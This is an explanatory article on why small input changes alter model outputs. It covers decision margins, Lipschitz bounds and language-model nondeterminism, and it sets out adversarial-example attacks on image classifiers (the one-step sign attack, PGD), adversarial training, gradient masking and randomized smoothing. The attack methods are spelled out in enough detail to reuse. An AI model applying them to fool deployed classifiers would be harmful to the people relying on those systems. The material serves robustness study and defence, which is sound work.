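# Why small input changes can alter a learned model's output, and how to explain this to non-experts

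## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to a small change?

In machine learning, sensitivity is the degree to which a model's output changes when its input changes. A model whose output never changed would be useless, so some sensitivity is necessary. It becomes a problem when people do not notice the input change or do not think it matters. A few altered pixel values can switch the label an image classifier gives to a photograph, a typing error or a reworded question can change a language model's answer, and a slightly higher income can turn a refused loan into an approved one. Engineers call any change to the input a perturbation, but "input change" is a plainer term.

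A learned model is a function that takes in numbers and returns one or more numbers. Its formula contains constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A scoring model may have a handful of weights, while a large language model has billions.

Pictures and sentences have to become numbers before a model can use them. *Lecture 2* of Stanford's computer vision course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) describes an image as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with three numbers (for red, green and blue) at each point. A picture of 800 by 600 points is then a list of 1.44 million numbers. With text, software first cuts the string into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI* (Regneri, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) applied word2vec,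 an early method for producing such vectors, to the products of the German retailer Otto and gave each product a vector of 100 numbers. Adding a comma to a sentence therefore changes the numbers the model receives, even if it barely changes the meaning for a reader. Text also can't change as gradually as a pixel's brightness can, because a word such as "not" is either in a sentence or missing from it.

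### A lender with three questions

What comes out of the model is a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Take an invented lender that asks for income, debt and years at the current address, with money in units of 10,000 euros, and computes

z = 0.8 × income − 1.2 × debt + 0.3 × years at address − 2.0

The lender approves the loan if z is at least 0. This rule is a standard linear classifier. *Linear Classification of data with Support Vector Machines* (2016) defines it as a weighted sum plus a constant, with a positive decision when the total is at least zero. Applicant A earns 39,000 euros, owes 10,000 and moved into their current home about ten weeks ago. Applicant B earns 60,000, also owes 10,000 and moved in three years ago.

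| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years | Score z | Decision | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.02 | refused | 0.014 |
| A with 500 euros more income | 3.95 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.02 | approved | 0.014 |
| B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.50 | approved | 1.70 |
| B with 500 euros more income | 6.05 | 1.0 | 3 | 2.54 | approved | 1.72 |

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, here every combination of income, debt and years for which z is exactly 0. With three inputs, it is a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. In a neural network that classifies photographs, it is a curved surface in a space with one dimension for each number in the picture.

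The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input value changes. For the lender it is (0.8, −1.2, 0.3), so one more unit of income raises the score by 0.8 and one more unit of debt lowers it by 1.2. Every applicant has the same gradient because the formula is a weighted sum. In a neural network the gradient differs from input to input, so the same small change can affect the output more for some inputs than for others.

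The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point of the boundary. For a linear score, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) gives it as the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient. The lender's gradient has length √(0.8² + 1.2² + 0.3²), or about 1.47, so A's margin is 0.02/1.47, or about 0.014. The smallest change that would get A approved combines 74 euros more income, 111 euros less debt and one more day at the address. If only income changed, B would have to lose 31,250 euros of it before the decision changed.

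A's margin depends on the units. If money were measured in thousands of euros, the margin would be 0.06, so margins are comparable only on the same scale. Researchers also use "margin" for a different quantity, the gap between a model's output scores, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out.

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it, and there are several. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists the number of values altered, the straight-line distance (known as L2) and the largest change to any single value (L-infinity). The last two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. If each pixel value is counted as a fraction of its full range, brightening every number in the 800 by 600 picture by one step out of 255 gives a largest single change of 1/255, which nobody would see, but a straight-line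 distance of about 4.7. Switching a single number from 0 to 255 gives 1 on both measures. The faint overall brightening is therefore the smaller change by L-infinity but the larger by L2. Tests therefore have to specify both a measure and the largest change allowed, which is usually written as the Greek letter epsilon.

### Close to the threshold, or steep?

Applicant A's decision flipped because A's score was already close to the cut-off. A 500-euro change in income moved A's and B's scores by the same amount, 0.04, so the table does not show that the model overreacts to income. Any cut-off on a continuous score leaves somebody just below it, and a better-trained model would only change who that is.

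A different lender's neural network, by contrast, gives a score of −2.5 at an income of 39,000 euros and +2.5 at 39,500, with everything else equal. The refusal at 39,000 looked secure, because the score was as far below the threshold as B's is above it, and nobody could tell from the score alone that another 500 euros would reverse the decision. Here the score itself changes steeply with income. If that is a fault, it lies in the shape of the function, and moving the threshold a little would not fix it.

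Both applicants have a small margin, since 500 euros moves either of them across the decision threshold. Telling the two cases apart requires both the score and the steepness. Raw scores alone are not enough to judge steepness. Multiplying all the first lender's scores by 100 would make A's score swing from −2 to +2 without changing any decision or margin. The size of a swing has to be judged against the spread of scores across ordinary applicants.

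Mathematicians combine the two quantities in one guarantee. The Lipschitz constant, L, is a ceiling on how fast the outputs can change per unit of input change. For a classifier that scores several categories, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) shows that an input change cannot alter a correct decision if its straight-line size is at most the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 × L. A narrower gap or a steeper function shortens this safe distance. A larger change does not necessarily alter the decision, because L describes the steepest place anywhere and the true distance to the boundary may be much longer. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) therefore works out a separate ceiling for the neighbourhood of each input.

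### Random, everyday and worst-case changes

The damage also depends on how the change came about. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier, a push in a random direction must, with high probability, be of the order of √d times the margin to change the label, where d is the number of input values. The result also applies to neural networks if the boundary does not curve too sharply. For the picture with 1.44 million numbers, √d is 1,200. A photograph can therefore be very close to a boundary and still keep its label under a good deal of random noise, because almost all directions run nearly parallel to the boundary.

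A worst-case change is the most damaging one within a size limit, and finding it takes a deliberate search. If the search finds a small change that makes the model wrong, the altered input is called an adversarial example. The margin is the length of the shortest change that flips the label. Even if the search is limited to a randomly chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues' formula puts the necessary change at about ten times the margin, which may still be too faint to see in a picture.

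Blur, fog and JPEG artifacts are everyday changes to an image, as opposed to changes in random directions or changes found by search. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, proposed measuring a model's average performance under these everyday changes, whereas adversarial tests measure its worst performance. They also built short sequences in which an image slides, tilts or brightens a little from frame to frame, and defined "flip probability" as the chance that the predicted label differs between one frame and the next. Computing it doesn't require correct labels, because it only measures whether the prediction changes.

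How bad an everyday change makes a picture look to a person is a poor guide to how much it will lower a model's accuracy. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 49 types of image change on openly available models that answer questions about pictures. On the more visual of their two tests, mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels, lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. Depending on the model, roughly 65 to 90% of mild changes lowered accuracy by no more than one point, so an average over all mild changes would hide the few that lower it substantially.

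### Different answers to the same input

Language models add a complication because their answers can differ even when the input is the same. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this randomness, and that at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token.

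A model can produce different texts from the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that one model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, produced 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a long sum can come out slightly differently when the order of addition changes, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

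Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the probabilities behind such texts over 50 runs of each test. Rounding disturbed the raw scores by similar amounts everywhere. The probabilities hardly moved when they were near 0 or 1, but they varied noticeably between about 0.2 and 0.8, where several tokens were close in probability. This is because softmax is flat at its ends and steep in the middle. The lender's scores behave the same way when converted to probabilities with the two-option version of softmax. A 500-euro change raises A from 49.5% to 50.5%, but B only from 92.4% to 92.7%.

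A model's output can vary between runs even when the input stays the same. This is a near-threshold effect, and it can easily be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. If someone changes one word in a question and gets a different answer, the word may not have caused the difference. Testing that requires running each wording several times.

Retraining can also change a model's output, even when the user's input stays the same. When Regneri and colleagues trained their product model five times on the same file, with 30 processes running in parallel, the lists of most similar products overlapped by only 75% on average.

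### When the output ought to change

These measurements can't show whether a response is a fault, because that depends on whether the correct answer changed. If a change preserves the input's meaning, the correct answer stays the same and so should the output. But a small change can also alter the correct answer, as when a tumour appears in a few pixels of a scan or "not" is added to a sentence, and a model that gives the same output as before is then wrong.

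Current language models often keep the same answer when a small change to the question should alter it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the models' internal workings. The negation lowers the score for "Madrid", but when "Madrid" starts with a large lead, the reduction can be too small to change the answer. Just as applicant B's distance from the boundary keeps trivial changes from affecting the outcome, a large lead can keep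 a model's answer the same even after a change that makes it wrong.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that image networks were too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, but models trained to withstand small changes still classified it as a 3. Another model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 of its range. Within that limit, the researchers made digits that people read differently from the originals. The model agreed with people on 60% of the digits made by an algorithm and 12% of those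 made by hand.

The guarantee held, but it rested on the false assumption that a change of that size never alters what the digit is. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that is always consistent with the correct labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier, so any convenient size limit will be too strict for some inputs and too loose for others.

It is often unclear how a scoring model should respond to a change, because nobody has a record of how the same applicant would have fared with different details. We can still check whether a decision responds to anything the person could do. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) trained models on the records of 29,400 defendants from New York State to predict rearrest within three years. They then tested variations in what could conceivably differ, letting prior arrests fall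 as far as zero and participation in programmes rise. For 17.3% of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, the test indicated that fewer than one in a hundred such variations would change the result. The models relied on age at release and a record of drug abuse, which the test held fixed, and a clean criminal history made almost no difference for these people.

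## How small a change can fool an image classifier, and can training prevent it?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a near-identical one, contrary to what early work on neural networks for image recognition had assumed. They took a picture, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel value within its valid range.

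Finding the exact smallest change that makes the network output a chosen label is too hard, so the researchers used an optimisation program to minimise a weighted sum of the change's size and the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the chosen label a low probability. By adjusting the relative weight of the two, they found changes barely large enough to switch the label.

The search succeeded on every picture tried, in several kinds of network. It made AlexNet, a well-known network for classifying photographs, label every picture in a randomly chosen set "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the change averaged about 0.0065 of the full range of a pixel value, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different structure or had been trained on a separate set of examples. The weakness was therefore not specific to one training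 run, and an attacker without access to a network can prepare adversarial examples on a substitute.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow optimisation with a single step. When applied to GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, this step changed each value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. One of the pictures became the field's standard illustration. The original shows a panda, and the network classifies the altered copy as a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a 2019 review).

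### Searching with the gradient

Training a network means computing how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The same calculation works for pixel values. The sign of each entry in the resulting gradient shows whether raising or lowering that pixel value would increase the loss for the correct label.

Goodfellow's step ignores how large the entries are and uses only their signs:

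altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The attack moves every input value up or down by the full limit ε, whichever increases the model's error. Against an approved applicant, the same attack on the invented lender would lower income, raise debt and shorten the time at the address, all by the same amount. Because the lender's score is a weighted sum, no other change within the limit would lower it more. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step may not find the most damaging change.

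The stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Suppose the size limit is 8/255, the step is 2/255 and one of the picture's values is 120. That value must stay between 112 and 128. If its gradient entry stays positive, four steps raise it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the software cuts it back to 128. All the other values move at the same time, which may turn the entry negative, and the next step then lowers the value to 126. The software also keeps every value between 0 and 255 so that the result is still a picture.

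A search of this kind could get stuck on a mediocre answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at clearly different altered pictures, but the loss was nearly the same each time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based search would find changes with much higher loss, though they accepted that a few isolated ones might exist.

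A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an altered image has fooled it. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. The digits remained readable, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under every change within the size limit. A picture counts as a failure if any allowed change produces a wrong label, even if the network labels the original correctly.

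Nobody can check this directly. The usual test collection, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, each stored as a list of 3,072 numbers. At a limit of 8/255, a typical number in the list can take 17 whole-number values, so one picture has 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, a figure with about 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore run strong searches for harmful changes and count the pictures for which every search fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this count is an upper bound on how many pictures have no harmful change. A successful search proves that a harmful change exists, but when every search fails, a better one might still find such a change.

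Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of search. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% robust accuracy for one training method under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a set of four searches. Some of these use the gradient, and one only tries changes and looks at the outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack so that results from different laboratories are comparable. Its organisers also accept lower figures from anyone who designs a better search for a particular model.

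Salvatore and colleagues report that a network with ordinary training labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0%, which is lower than random guessing among the ten categories would achieve. For every picture the network gets right, some change of at most eight brightness steps per value makes it mislabel the picture.

### Shifts, blur, noise and weather

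Everyday changes, such as random noise, do much less damage than changes of the same size found by searching for errors. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on the same small network for handwritten digits. The searched changes averaged 0.058 of the pixel range and made the network misclassify every digit. Larger random noise, at 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. With so much noise that the digits were hard to read, the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

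Blur and bad weather fall between these extremes. Mild glass blur reduced accuracy only slightly in Saxena and colleagues' tests, whereas worst-case changes reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to zero. The comparison is rough because the models Saxena and colleagues tested answered questions about pictures, while the CIFAR-10 network classified them.

The usual size limit excludes small shifts, even though a person wouldn't notice a photograph sliding sideways by one pixel. The shift changes some values along a sharp edge between black and white by the full 255 steps, which is one of the largest possible changes by the L-infinity measure. Many image networks also shrink the picture as they process it, keeping only some positions in a grid. A one-pixel shift changes which details land on those positions, and this can change the scores. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't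 measure this instability, but the flip probability that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined does.

The same is true of fog, snow and blur, so RobustBench tests everyday changes separately, using a set of degraded pictures called CIFAR-10-C. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) argue in *A.I. Robustness*, a survey of about 370 papers, that these natural changes are a common danger in practice and need more attention. Their opening examples include a Tesla driving system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, without any attacker, and another that was misled by stickers on the road. Average performance in rain may matter more for a car's camera than the worst case within 8/255. For a filter that people have a reason to evade, the worst case matters more because somebody will search for it.

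### Training on worst-case changes

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding noise to the training pictures hardly helped. Their digit network had misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, and it still misclassified 86.2% after training with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on the score, so the network rarely sees the harmful combinations during training. Training on adversarial examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%, but the network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining wrong answers.

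Mądry and colleagues gave this method, adversarial training, its standard mathematical form:

minimise over the weights w: the average, over training pictures x with labels y, of [ the maximum, over changes δ within the size limit, of the loss of w on (x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the search for the worst change to one picture. The minimum outside is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In practice, the software takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and then updates the weights so that the altered pictures get their correct labels. It has to search again for every batch, because a change that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights.

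If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those pictures. PGD only approximates the maximum, and the loss stays well above zero on anything harder than digits. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also found that the method needs larger networks than ordinary training, because a boundary that stays clear of every picture has a more complicated shape. RobustBench lists a network from their paper at 44.04% under AutoAttack, so their estimate has held up well against later searches.

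Progress since then has come largely from bigger networks and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network on 300 million synthetic pictures from image generators (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024), which leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71%. The newest model on RobustBench in July 2026 dated from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The table gives the leaders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 categories of small pictures) and ImageNet (1,000 categories of larger photographs).

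| Collection | Size limit | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The size limit on changes is half as large in the ImageNet row, so its 62.12% doesn't show that photographs in 1,000 categories are easier to defend than small pictures in 100 categories.

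The training also protects mainly against the kind of change it uses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, measures the size of a change by L-infinity, by straight-line distance, and by the sum of all the individual changes. It reports that testing with all three exposes failures that testing with only one misses.

### The price in accuracy and computing

The last column of the table overstates how much robust training reduces accuracy, because the most accurate models differ from the robust ones in more than their training. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers). Where an exact match existed, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet gap amounts to about one extra error in every twelve unaltered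 photographs.

These averages include many older models, and the best recent ones do better on CIFAR-10, the easiest collection. The ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness is a WideResNet-28-10. RobustBench lists a network with the same architecture, adversarially trained on 20 million synthetic pictures, at 92.16% ordinary and 67.73% robust accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy is less than three points lower, though the extra pictures would probably have helped the ordinary network too. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network, reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. The loss of ordinary accuracy is now small on CIFAR-10, but the leading robust model on CIFAR-100 is still about 21 points behind the best ordinary model.

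The other drawback is the amount of computing required. Each training step includes a search with ten gradient calculations, and Bartoldson and colleagues say this makes it take nine times as much computing as an ordinary step. Training their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. By fitting curves to the results of many smaller training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% no matter how much computing was used. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

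Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers the altered pictures that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy on this test also levels off near 90%. In about one case in ten, the search had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted it. Tramèr and colleagues had demonstrated the same problem with handwritten digits, and here it occurs in photographs at the standard limit on the size of the change. The study was small, but if the estimate is right, the leading network is about 16 points below human accuracy, rather than the 26 points it would be if people scored 100%.

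A faster form of adversarial training uses one gradient step instead of ten. Partway through training, the network can become resistant to that one step but lose its resistance to longer searches, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that two of four fast methods ended with 0% robust accuracy at a size limit of 12/255. One of those two still had an ordinary accuracy of about 80%, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the failure.

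*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in half of its runs and a safeguard that prevented the collapse in all four runs that used it. With the safeguard, a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Under a second strong test, it came within a tenth of a percentage point of a network trained with the full search. The collapse therefore seems avoidable, at least for small networks, but it is a good reason to test a fast-trained network with a longer search than the one used in its training.

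### Defences that stronger tests broke

Many other defences looked good when they were published but later failed. Several are at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. One that appeared at a leading conference in 2019 has 0.28% robust accuracy, another from 2020 has 0.26%, and a third has 0.00%. All three classify about 89 to 94% of unaltered images correctly but offer practically no protection against adversarial changes.

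The usual reason is that the defence hampers the search for adversarial examples without removing them. A gradient-based search needs a slope to follow. If a defence makes the loss flat around each picture, or breaks it into tiny jumps, the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, and the search stalls even though harmful changes are still close by. Specialists call this gradient masking. One way around it is to calculate the gradient as if the part of the network that disrupts it were smooth. Another is to search on a different network and transfer the result, which works because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, changes that fool one network often fool another. A third is to try many changes without using gradients and keep the ones that do harm.

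AutoAttack combines several searches to catch such cases, but it has missed some. On RobustBench, including its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the organisers have lowered the scores of several defences that add to an existing robust network. The cases below involve two techniques: MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, and the stable neural ODE, which adds a block whose internal state should settle back after a disturbance.

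| Addition and underlying network | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under a stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

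In all four cases the apparent gain vanished, and the final score was lower than the network's score without the addition. For the stable neural ODE, the stronger test mostly involved running the search on the underlying network and transferring the resulting pictures to the network with the addition. For MeanSparse, it involved replacing the added operation with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients.

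These corrections also cast doubt on the ImageNet leader's score of 62.12%, because that network uses MeanSparse and the score comes from AutoAttack. Scores from plain adversarial training have been much more stable. For most such networks on the leaderboard, the best known attack lowers the AutoAttack score by less than a tenth of a point, if at all.

### Guarantees from noisy copies

A mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy without relying on a search for attacks, which gives only an upper bound. RobustBench lists one small network that is proven to classify 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly for changes of up to 8/255, while its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures. The trade-off is an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%. These proofs track the possible range of every internal value through the network,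 and in a large network the ranges tend to become too wide to be useful.

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019, and RobustBench's documentation cites it as an example of a provable guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network labels all the copies, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, and p is more than one half, then the answer stays the same for every change with a straight-line size below

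R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The formula holds because changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and clouds with nearby centres overlap almost completely. For any network, a change of length d cannot push the winning label's share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.2 could reduce the share from 90% to 68% at worst, which is still enough to win the vote. The worst case reaches 50% at a length of 0.32, so the guarantee covers only changes shorter than that.

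A radius of 0.32 is small by the leaderboard's standards. In a CIFAR-10 picture, altering all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a straight-line distance of 1.74. To cover that distance with σ = 0.25, the network would have to give the winning label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. Nobody can establish that by sampling. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, we could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise would widen the radius, but it also hides detail in the picture, so the network makes more mistakes. The method also multiplies the computation needed for every answer by the number of copies.

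The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before when used alone. The guarantee also means only that the answer will stay the same within the radius. A wrong answer therefore stays wrong throughout the radius, and if a change within the radius turns the picture into something else, the label stays the same when it should change.

Most everyday changes to a picture fall outside the certified radius. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by two steps out of 255 moves it 0.43 in straight-line distance, and shifts, fog and blur usually move it much further. A network with a certificate for 0.32 therefore still needs a separate test on ordinary poor-quality photographs.

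## How can many tiny changes add up to a large effect?

A picture contains so many values that a model's score can change a lot even when no single value changes much. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the standard explanation, starting from a weighted sum like the invented lender's score. For such a score, the worst change is their one-step attack, which moves every value by the full limit ε. It shifts the score by

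largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For n values with an average weight size of m, the shift is ε × m × n. It grows with the number of values, even though ε stays the same.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 points, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001 and that each value can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one value shifts the score by at most about 0.00003. Changing every value by the full amount, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.72. If the score is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, a probability of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.20. Adding 4.72 raises the score to about 2.5 and the probability to about 93%.

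If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel out. The typical total then grows only with the square root of the number of values, so it is 0.0314 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012. That would move the probability from 10% to 10.1%. The deliberate change has 388 times the effect, although both changes alter every value by exactly 8/255 and so are the same size by L-infinity and by straight-line distance. This is why ordinary noise does little harm. To match the deliberate change by luck, the noise's effect would have to be 388 standard deviations from its average.

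With few inputs, the worst change has little more effect than a random one. For the lender's three weights, the worst change shifts the score by 2.3 × ε, and a random one typically shifts it by about 1.5 × ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits, but 99% after they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction given by the model's weights. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message in an innocent-looking picture) because the model responds strongly to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even when other patterns in the picture are much stronger.

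### From a weighted sum to a deep network

Close to a given input, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its input values, where the weights are the entries of the gradient. If each input value can change by at most a small amount ε, the output can therefore shift by up to about ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks stay nearly linear over the distances that matter, because designers choose nearly linear parts to make training easier. The most common such part, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For comparison, they attacked an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its errors, while a linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. However,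 RBF networks generalise poorly, so switching to them is not an easy solution.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that networks are nearly linear. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into pieces, and its gradient is constant within each piece. They calculated every piece on the straight line between a picture and its adversarial copy. The line crossed many pieces, whereas it would lie in just one if the network were linear over that distance. In an ordinary digit-recognition network, the pieces were typically 1.36 times as dense as on a line in a random direction. Across all the pictures tested, the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at its start by more than 250% on average.

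This refutes the strict version of the linear account, but tiny changes can still add up in a network that is far from linear. The exact shift in the output is the sum, over all input values, of each value's change times its average gradient along the straight line from the original input to the changed one. Suppose that in the 224 by 224 example this average had the same sign as the starting gradient for only 60% of the values. The other 40% would then push the output in the opposite direction and reduce the shift to a fifth, or 0.94. That is still 78 times the typical shift from changes with random signs.

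A guarantee about how far the output can shift requires an upper limit, not an approximation. The Lipschitz constant provides one by limiting how many times larger the output change can be than the input change. Multiplying the limits of a network's layers gives a limit for the whole network. If one layer can at most double the size of a change and the next can at most triple it, together they can make it at most six times larger. Ten layers that can each double it give a limit of 1,024 times. For a layer of weighted sums, the limit is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input. A ReLU never makes a change larger. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such limits for the layers of AlexNet and suggested penalising large ones during training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the same product as an upper bound for a network.

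The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much higher than the network's true constant, so a high product alone does not show that a network is unstable. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product as probably the most popular bound for large networks, but potentially "overly conservative". Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore also calculates a lower bound, from the largest gradient found at a sample of inputs.

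### Why most points are near an edge

A second explanation comes from geometry and makes no assumption about the model's weights. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its edge. If we trim 1% from both ends of every side of a cube, 94% of the volume remains in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, only about 10⁻²⁷ of the volume remains.

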